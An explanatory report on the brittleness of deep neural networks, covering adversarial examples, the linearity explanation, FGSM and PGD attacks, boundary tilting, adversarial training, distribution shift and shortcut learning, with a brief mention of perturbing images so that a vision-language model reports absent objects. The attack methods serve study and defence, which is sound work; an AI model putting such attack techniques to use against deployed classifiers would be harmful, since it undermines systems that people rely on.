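# Why deep neural networks are brittle: linearity, training objectives, distribution shift and shortcuts

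## What brittleness means and the four explanations for it

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure adjusts them until the outputs match the right answers on a large collection of examples. Deep neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition after 2012 and are now also used for speech, text and medical scans. Many score almost perfectly on their developers' tests but fail when the input changes in a way that a person would hardly notice.

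In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, recognised correctly, and changed the pixels by amounts too small to notice. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture shown in the paper "ostrich". Current systems fail in the same way. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) had full access to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They could often make it report an object that was not there without changing any pixel by more than 1.6 per cent of its range.

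This sort of failure can happen without anyone tampering with the input. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

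In a third case, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial image-tagging service tagged a cow on a pasture as "cow" with 99 per cent confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top tags included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". The service apparently relied heavily on the background.

In this report, brittleness means a large loss of accuracy from a change that should not alter the right answer. Some writers define it more narrowly. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), for instance, equates it with worse performance on inputs that differ from the training data. This report uses the broader definition because the narrower one assumes one of the candidate explanations, distribution shift.

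### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An input image is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel for colour images), usually scaled from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness. The network $f$ turns $x$ into one score per class, $f(x)_1, \dots, f(x)_C$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities.

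Training uses a loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, to measure how wrong an output is, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $y$ for the correct class. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. If a network gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cow, the loss is about 0.1; if it gives 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

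Gradient descent reduces the loss gradually. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, then repeats this with another batch of examples, many thousands of times.

The same calculus works with the roles reversed. Hold the parameters fixed and ask how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes: the answer is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. The algorithm that computes the parameter gradient, backpropagation, yields the input gradient at almost no extra cost. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, point out, attacking a network is therefore very much like training one. The trainer searches over parameters to lower the loss, and the attacker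 searches over small changes $\delta$ to the input to raise it. For a small enough change, the input gradient predicts the result:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta .$$

The right-hand side is a straight-line approximation. The network's local linearity around a given input is how closely the true loss follows this approximation there.

### What training minimises and what a test set measures

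Developers want a low loss on inputs that the network has not met. Suppose that some source, written $\mathcal{D}$, produces pairs of inputs and correct labels. The quantity of interest is the average loss over everything $\mathcal{D}$ could produce, but nobody can compute that average, because nobody has all the data. Training therefore uses the $N$ labelled examples at hand and looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

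Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik treated it as one of two general principles for learning from data, and nearly all standard classifier training follows it.

A low training loss proves little by itself, since a large network can memorise its examples. So developers split their data at random before they begin. They train the network on the larger part, the training set, and keep back the rest, the test set, to measure accuracy at the end. Many also keep a third part for choosing settings along the way. A network that has only memorised its examples will do badly on the test set.

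The random split rests on the assumption that training data, test data and the data in later use are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that they all come independently from the same source. Under that assumption, the test set estimates accuracy precisely. With 10,000 test images and a measured accuracy of 95 per cent, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. More test images would reduce the error further, but they would still only estimate accuracy on $\mathcal{D}$, and such an estimate misses each of the opening cases for a different reason.

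The altered ostrich pictures are inputs that $\mathcal{D}$ would almost never produce. A random sample will not contain them, however large it is, so someone has to search for them. The third hospital is a different source, and a sample from the other two carries no direct information about it. The cow on the beach occurs in $\mathcal{D}$, but rarely. If 2 per cent of the cow photographs lack grass, a rule that detects grass instead of cows gets only those cow photographs wrong, plus any pictures that show grass but no cow, and the total may look like ordinary error. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that as long as the test data share a source with the training data, nobody can tell a rule based on the intended property from one based on a coincidental cue that predicts the label equally well.

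The model with the best test score can be the more brittle one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that a model that relied less on a coincidental cue could lose accuracy on the ordinary test set while becoming more robust when the cue changed.

### Measuring small changes

To study invisible changes, researchers need a way to say how large a change is. They use a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into a single size. Take a grey image of only four pixels, with brightnesses (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90), and two ways of altering it:

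- Change A moves every pixel by 0.01, up or down: (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01, −0.01).
- Change B moves one pixel by 0.02 and leaves the rest alone: (+0.02, 0, 0, 0).

The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel, so it is 0.01 for A and 0.02 for B. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.0001} = 0.02$ for A and also 0.02 for B. The two changes are therefore equally large by the Euclidean norm, but B is twice as large as A by the maximum norm.

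A perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. A budget of 0.01 in the maximum norm allows A but not B. Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, so researchers write budgets as fractions of 255, where 1/255 is one step. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended networks, set the usual maximum-norm budgets at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The usual Euclidean budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not interchangeable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and moving all of them by 8/255 changes the image by about 1.7 in the Euclidean norm, more than three times the Euclidean budget.

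All these values are meant to ensure that no change within the budget alters the true label. Whether a given bound achieves that, and whether a real attacker would stay within it, is a matter of judgement, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks researchers to justify the bound they choose. Budgets of this kind do not describe changes of setting, such as a new hospital or a beach.

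Two measures of accuracy follow. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \;\text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\Big].$$

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Making no change is always allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust of 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks published between 2018 and 2024 had a clean accuracy of 93.6 per cent and a robust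 accuracy of 75.28 per cent at 8/255. The best ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 99.5 per cent.

### Four explanations

*Linearity.* Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that networks respond almost linearly to small changes in the input. On this account, many tiny changes that each push the loss in the same direction add up to a large one. Suppose the input gradient of the four-pixel image is (2, −1, 0.5, −3). Change A then raises the loss by 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.065, because each entry of A has the same sign as the corresponding entry of the gradient. A photograph has many thousands of such terms. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) builds this kind of change in one step.

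*Objective mismatch* is the explanation that models are brittle because training optimises something other than what users want. Empirical risk minimisation minimises average loss on data from the training source. A model can achieve a low average loss and still fail on the worst-case change to an input within a set limit, or on data from another hospital. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues write in their lecture notes that adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets them wrong) should not surprise anyone.

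*Distribution shift* means that the data in use differ from the training data, for example because they come from a different scanner, different patients or a camera in a different valley. A low loss on data from the old source does not guarantee a low loss on data from the new one, so accuracy can fall even if training did everything it was designed to do.

*Shortcuts.* Many properties of an image may predict its label, and a network can learn to rely on a spurious feature, which is only correlated with the label in the training data (the grass), instead of a core feature, which determines the label (the animal). Geirhos and colleagues call the resulting decision rule a shortcut because it does well on the usual test but fails when conditions change.

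The four explanations concern different things, though they are often presented as rivals. Linearity concerns the shape of the trained network's function near an input, regardless of how that function came about. Objective mismatch concerns the criterion training used to select the function. Distribution shift is a fact about the data, and one could in principle establish it without looking at any network. The shortcut explanation concerns which properties of the input the network uses.

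All four explanations can apply to a single failure, such as the ostrich pictures. The network's near-linear response would explain how such a small change could move the scores so far, and the averaged loss would explain why training never corrected it. The altered pictures also come from an attacker, a source with no counterpart in the training data, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* lists this as one form of distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues hold that invisible changes like these act on patterns that really predict the label, so adversarial examples are at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning.

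The balance of explanations is different in the pneumonia case, where shortcuts, distribution shift and the training objective all seem to play a part but linearity has no obvious one. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from one of the two training hospitals (34.2 per cent against 1.2 per cent), and Zech and colleagues showed that a network could tell the hospitals apart almost without error. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled data. Within each training hospital, their network scored only 0.805 and 0.733, no better than the 0.815 it reached at the third hospital. So the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 seems to reflect the loss of the hospital cue more than any special difficulty in the new X-rays, though the third hospital's score is uncertain because it had only 39 pneumonia cases.

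Distribution shift and shortcuts are also not fully separate explanations. A shortcut is a weakness in the network, and a shift in the data exposes it. Moving a network to a new hospital harms its performance only if its decisions depend on something that differs between hospitals. Similarly, relying on grass to recognize cows causes no errors as long as every cow stands in a field.

Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation accounts for. Goodfellow and colleagues called linearity the primary cause of adversarial examples, a much stronger claim than saying it contributes. If they are right, a network with a less linear response near its inputs should resist most small attacks even when trained on the same photographs. If the predictive patterns in the photographs matter more, changing the training data should help, and networks with quite different designs should fail on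 the same altered images.

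## The discovery of adversarial examples and the linear explanation

Designers of spam filters and malware detectors have long faced opponents who alter inputs on purpose. Before 2013, methods for finding the best alteration worked for little beyond linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes by whether the total is above a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended the attack to any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks. The method follows the gradient to lower an input's "malicious" score, within a limit on the total change to the input.

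Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on malicious-PDF detectors that counted how often about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. A linear detector missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attacker could simply add the most useful keyword up to its limit, then move on to the next. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade only because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, which gave the search almost no gradient to follow. The attack on the networks worked far better once it included a term that favoured similarity to known harmless files.

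Nobody needs to hide a few extra keywords in a PDF, but the changes behind the ostrich pictures had to be invisible. To find them, Szegedy and colleagues took an image $x$ and a wrong class $t$ of their choice and solved

$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\| + L(\theta, x+\delta, t), \qquad \text{with every pixel of } x+\delta \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network towards $t$. They used a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, L-BFGS, and searched for a value of $c$ at which the change was just large enough. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

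They ran their more detailed tests on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. In these tests, the direction of a change to an image mattered far more than its size. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel were enough to make a small network misclassify every digit. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right.

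Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to make them, an effect researchers call transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Digits altered to fool the first network gave the second an error rate of only 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 43 per cent, while noise of that size caused only 2.7 per cent.

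### The pocket hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets", regions so improbable that a test set almost never includes an example from one, but so numerous that almost every image is near one. They compared them to the rational numbers, which are those that can be written as fractions. A real number drawn at random is almost never rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

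Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier. It correctly labels irrational numbers as positive or negative and mislabels rational ones. It would score perfectly on any random test and have an error next to every test point, but they saw no reason why training would produce such a strange rule. The usual explanation for adversarial examples at the time was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so their outputs can change sharply between training examples.

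Szegedy and colleagues made a calculation that seemed to fit that answer. For each of AlexNet's eight main layers, they computed an upper limit on how much the layer could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. They warned that a large upper limit does not prove that such magnification happens.

Their MNIST results also contained evidence against the idea. An average change of 0.062 per pixel made a softmax classifier with no hidden layers, which is a linear model, get every digit wrong. For two networks with two hidden layers, the figures were 0.058 and 0.065. The linear model was about as easy to fool as these networks, even though a linear model cannot contain pockets.

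### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the linear case. Let the score be $w \cdot x + b$, with $n$ inputs and one weight for each. If an attacker adds $\delta$, the score changes by

$$w \cdot \delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \delta_i .$$

Within a maximum-norm budget of $\varepsilon$, each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and the full size $\varepsilon$, so the best choice is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The score rises by

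$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with $n$.

For a CIFAR-10 image, with $n = 3{,}072$, $m = 0.02$ and the usual perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the score moves by $0.0314 \times 0.02 \times 3{,}072 \approx 1.93$. If the signs of the perturbation are random instead, most of the terms cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical change is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n} \approx 0.035$, about 55 times smaller.

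Logistic regression is a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. A score of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 82 per cent. The aligned change can push the score down to −0.43, or 39 per cent, and reverse the decision. The random change moves the probability by less than one percentage point. This explains why networks that tolerate heavy noise can fail on a much smaller, deliberately chosen change.

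Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Others use maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions. Designers chose these units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that this near-linearity also makes the networks vulnerable to adversarial examples.

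### The fast gradient sign method

If the loss is close to a straight line around an image, the input gradient takes the place of the weights. The attacker wants to maximise $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$ without moving any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, which is the same problem as before and has the same solution:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. For each image, it needs one pass of backpropagation, whereas the L-BFGS search has to solve an optimisation problem.

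For logistic regression the method is exact, since no other change within the size limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original digits and 99 per cent of those altered with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Changes of that size are clearly visible, but they argued that the size was acceptable because MNIST pixels are practically either ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

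With the same budget, a softmax classifier for all ten digits had an error rate of 99.9 per cent and a maxout network 89.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet network, changed its label for one example image at $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store.

The success of such a crude method is evidence for the linear explanation, since a single gradient would predict the loss poorly if the loss curved sharply within the allowed perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted a maxout network's ten class scores for one digit as they moved the image further along the attack direction. The scores followed a few long straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$. But the attack can work even if the loss is not linear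 over the whole step, because the gradient only has to point in a harmful direction.

### Tests of rival ideas

Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ to test three other possible explanations available in 2014. The first was that each network might have its own quirks, which averaging several networks would remove. The second was that networks might need training on noisy images. The third was that a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, might detect the altered images.

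| Model | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Maxout network trained with random ±ε noise | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network trained with uniform noise up to ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
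| Maxout network trained on FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Averaging twelve networks did not help, as the group's error was 87.9 per cent even when the attack targeted only one of them. Training with noise did almost nothing, as expected from the arithmetic above. A random change has, on average, no effect on a linear score, so noise rarely produces a difficult training example. The generative model had an error rate of 0.88 per cent on clean digits but failed on nearly all the attacked ones. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that testing one such model does not rule out other forms of generative training as a defence.

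The radial basis function (RBF) network was the one clearly nonlinear design in the comparison. Its units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. It still got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2 per cent, against 60.6 per cent on clean digits, so it was resistant only in that it was hardly ever confidently wrong. The measured error rate may also be too low, because a one-step attack works badly where the score is flat, as Biggio and colleagues had found with their networks.

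A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data, so a nearly linear network should classify meaningless images with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network made this error on 98.35 per cent of the images, the softmax classifier on 59.8 per cent and the RBF network on none.

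RBF units were not a practical replacement. They do not recognise an object after it has moved or changed shape. When Goodfellow and colleagues built deeper networks with enough RBF-like behaviour to resist attack, the networks could not even fit their training data well.

### Training on FGSM examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into a small network's training data and brought its MNIST error below 1.2 per cent. Dropout, a standard method that switches off random units during training, gave about 1.3 per cent. Their method of finding adversarial examples was too slow for larger experiments, but FGSM was fast enough.

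For logistic regression one can write down the result of training on the worst change. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$. The attack lowers the correct class's score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so the loss becomes

$$\log\!\Big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| \,-\, y(w \cdot x + b)}\Big).$$

Training now pushes the total weight down, but this effect weakens for any example that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin. A standard penalty on the total weight pushes just as hard however wide the margin is. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied one to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was strong enough to keep the network's error on its training set above 5 per cent.

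Deep networks have no such formula, so Goodfellow et al. averaged the loss on each clean example with the loss on its FGSM version, and recomputed the FGSM examples as the network changed. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, and then to an average of 0.782 per cent with a larger network and a better rule for when to stop training.

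The result shows that a deep network can learn to resist at least this attack, which a linear model cannot do because it cannot keep its score constant around each training image and still give different images different scores. But the 17.9 per cent error rate was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, and the network's average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4 per cent. Stronger attacks soon led researchers to multi-step adversarial training.

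### Why one attack fools several models

It is hard to explain with isolated pockets of error why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the errors sat at precise, scattered points, two networks trained on different images should rarely share them and should not give the same wrong answer. On the linear account, an attack needs only a direction that raises the loss and a large enough step. Many directions work, so an example that fools one network has a fair chance of fooling another. This also fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose changes transferred poorly at the minimum size and much better when enlarged.

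Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models agree on the wrong class because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier. They made adversarial examples with a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. The softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 54.6 per cent of the time, and the RBF network did so 16.0 per cent of the time. Much of that gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. When each model was compared with the maxout network only on examples that both got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with it 84.6 per cent of the time and the RBF network 54.3 per cent.

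The higher figure for the linear model supports their proposal. But 54.3 per cent is also high for a model chosen because it is nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that even the RBF network behaves partly like a linear model. Alternatively, all three models may have learned the same predictive patterns from the data, which would make them agree whatever the shape of their functions.

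In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether adversarial examples are isolated. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest point at which a network's decision changes, then for the nearest such point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to these points grew slowly and smoothly, and even after 50 directions the changes to an ordinary network's images were not yet noticeable. The boundary was also close in most of the directions they sampled in between, although they could measure it only where the altered image stayed within the valid range of brightness. They concluded that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued.

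### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin accepted that linear models can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity and many dimensions are enough to produce them. They pointed out that the original score, $w \cdot x$, is also a sum of $n$ terms. If the image gets larger while the weights and pixel values stay similar, the score grows along with the attacker's effect on it. For a linear classifier, the smallest budget that reaches the boundary is

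$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|} = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{mn}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had considered only the growth of the denominator. Tanay and Griffin's point was that the numerator may grow just as fast.

They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, about 50 times as many dimensions. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Making the classifiers mislabel 99 per cent of the digits required a change with a Euclidean size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions did not make the classifier more vulnerable. The test is limited because enlarging a picture mostly adds near-copies of existing pixels. Later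 theoretical work concluded that vulnerability grows with the square root of $n$ for networks with standard starting weights.

They also built a high-dimensional linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image had 10,000 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted every pixel on the right equally. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey. Anyone can see this change of 0.5 per pixel, and the resulting image really is halfway between the classes.

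In their view, a classifier's vulnerability depends on the angle of its boundary relative to the data. Suppose inputs have two coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0 in the data. The rule "is $x_1$ positive?" makes no mistakes, and every point is at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The rule "is $x_1 + 10x_2$ positive?" makes no mistakes either, because $x_2$ is always 0, but its boundary is tilted and passes within $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.1$ of every point. An attacker can change the answer by moving $x_2$ by just over a tenth, and no test set drawn from the data would reveal the problem.

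Real images vary a little in almost every direction, so tilting the boundary rarely leaves every label unchanged, but it can change very few. In one worked case, the data varied a thousand times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 10 to 90 per cent of a right angle towards the narrow direction changed only 0.2 per cent of the labels. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, showed that for linear classifiers, an adversarial example exists whenever an input is further from the true boundary than from the model's. One can also exist when the input is closer to the true boundary, if the two boundaries are badly enough aligned.

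Tanay and Griffin argued that tilting comes from overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training set. They varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every training example exactly, and compared each resulting classifier with a simple rule that assigns an image to the class whose average image is nearest. With strong regularisation, the classifier's weights pointed within 4.5 degrees of the direction used by that rule. With weak regularisation, the angle was about 83 degrees, the classifier made more errors on new digits, and much smaller changes fooled it. Those changes looked like fine noise, as they do for deep networks. The changes that fool a well-regularised linear model on MNIST are larger and resemble the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Tanay and Griffin therefore doubted that Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic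 regression example was the same phenomenon as the invisible changes to ImageNet photographs.

All this evidence comes from linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesised that their explanation extends to deep networks, and said they did not know how to regularise such networks effectively. Their explanation also has difficulty accounting for why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since the decision boundaries of networks that overfit separate sets of images should tilt in different ways. Ten years later, Paiton and colleagues still listed the link between boundary shape and overfitting as a question for future work.

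### How far linearity goes

The linear account explains how a tiny change can have a large effect and why random noise of the same size is nearly harmless. It does not explain where the weights come from, so it cannot predict which data sets will produce vulnerable models. The two conditions it relies on, linearity and many dimensions, are present for both the black-and-white images and the enlarged digits, but the expected result does not occur.

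A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space. Petersen and Zech proved that the linear argument still holds for such a network if the region around an image is large enough to contain the step that reverses the decision. For one simplified kind of data, *Feature Averaging* (2024) proved that training itself produces a nearly linear network and that adversarial examples result.

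If the loss were exactly linear within the perturbation budget, FGSM would be the best possible attack, and taking more steps would not improve it. In practice, attacks that recompute the gradient and take several steps succeed more often. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) concludes from this that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at that scale. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise the same objection to the linear explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

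Paiton and colleagues found that ordinary networks had curved decision boundaries and that adversarial training made them flatter, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are "too linear". This does not contradict the arithmetic of small changes. Changing each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift a linear model's score by at most $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which depends on how steep the score is, so a linear function with a gentle slope is safe from small changes.

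## Training for the worst case instead of the average

Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network's slope gentle, because the average loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore replaced the average loss with a worst-case one:

$$\text{average case:}\quad \min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

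$$\text{worst case:}\quad \min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i)$$

The attacker searches for the allowed change to each example that maximizes the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer searches for the weights that minimize the average of these maximum losses (the outer minimum). If an example's maximum loss is low enough, no allowed change can make the model misclassify it. Goodfellow and colleagues were solving a rough version of this problem when they trained on FGSM examples, which approximate the inner maximum by treating the loss as linear in the input.

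### Projected gradient descent and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which amounts to FGSM repeated in small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the input gradient there and move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has left its allowed range back to the edge of that range. This is the projection, written $\Pi$.
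4. Repeat from step 2 with a fresh gradient.

In symbols, $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8 brightness steps and seven moves of 2 steps each. A pixel with brightness 100 can range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 105 and the gradient is positive twice, the pixel moves to 107, then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel moves back down. FGSM cannot make such corrections because it computes only one gradient.

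The training loop takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current network, computes the parameter gradient on the altered images with their original labels, and updates the parameters once. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

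Changing a network's parameters also changes which alteration to an image is worst, so a parameter step computed on attacked images might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it will if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found many local maxima of the loss, far apart but almost equal in height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find much higher ones.

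In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scored 93.81 per cent on clean images and zero under ten-step PGD. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3 per cent on clean images, 56.1 per cent under FGSM and 45.8 per cent under 20-step PGD. When they trained on FGSM examples instead, with the same perturbation budget, the network learned to classify those examples correctly but had no resistance to PGD.

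Training on the same photographs with a new objective raised robust accuracy from about zero to nearly half. This is the most direct evidence for objective mismatch, but it does not rule out linearity as the mechanism, because adversarial training also changes how linear a network is near its inputs.

### Robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reported that a network trained to withstand adversarial attacks classified nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47 per cent of the test images. A better optimiser would not have helped much, because training had already reached its worst-case goal on the examples it had.

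In a simple model, this gap is provably unavoidable without more examples. Two classes form clouds of points around opposite centres in $d$ dimensions. Each coordinate carries a signal of about 1 under random noise proportional to $d^{1/4}$. One labelled example is then enough to classify new points with 99 per cent accuracy, however large $d$ is. Robust accuracy requires about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For a fixed perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, a problem with 100 times as many dimensions therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples. With too few examples, no learning method can do much better than guessing.

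The simplest learning rule shows why. It flips the signs of one class, averages the $n$ examples, and uses the result as its weights. Each weight is then a signal of about 1 plus noise of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. On a clean new point, the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the point, so most of it cancels when the score is summed. But an attacker can shift the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and noise adds to that sum in every coordinate. The attack weakens only when $n$ reaches about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, which is enough examples to average the noise away.

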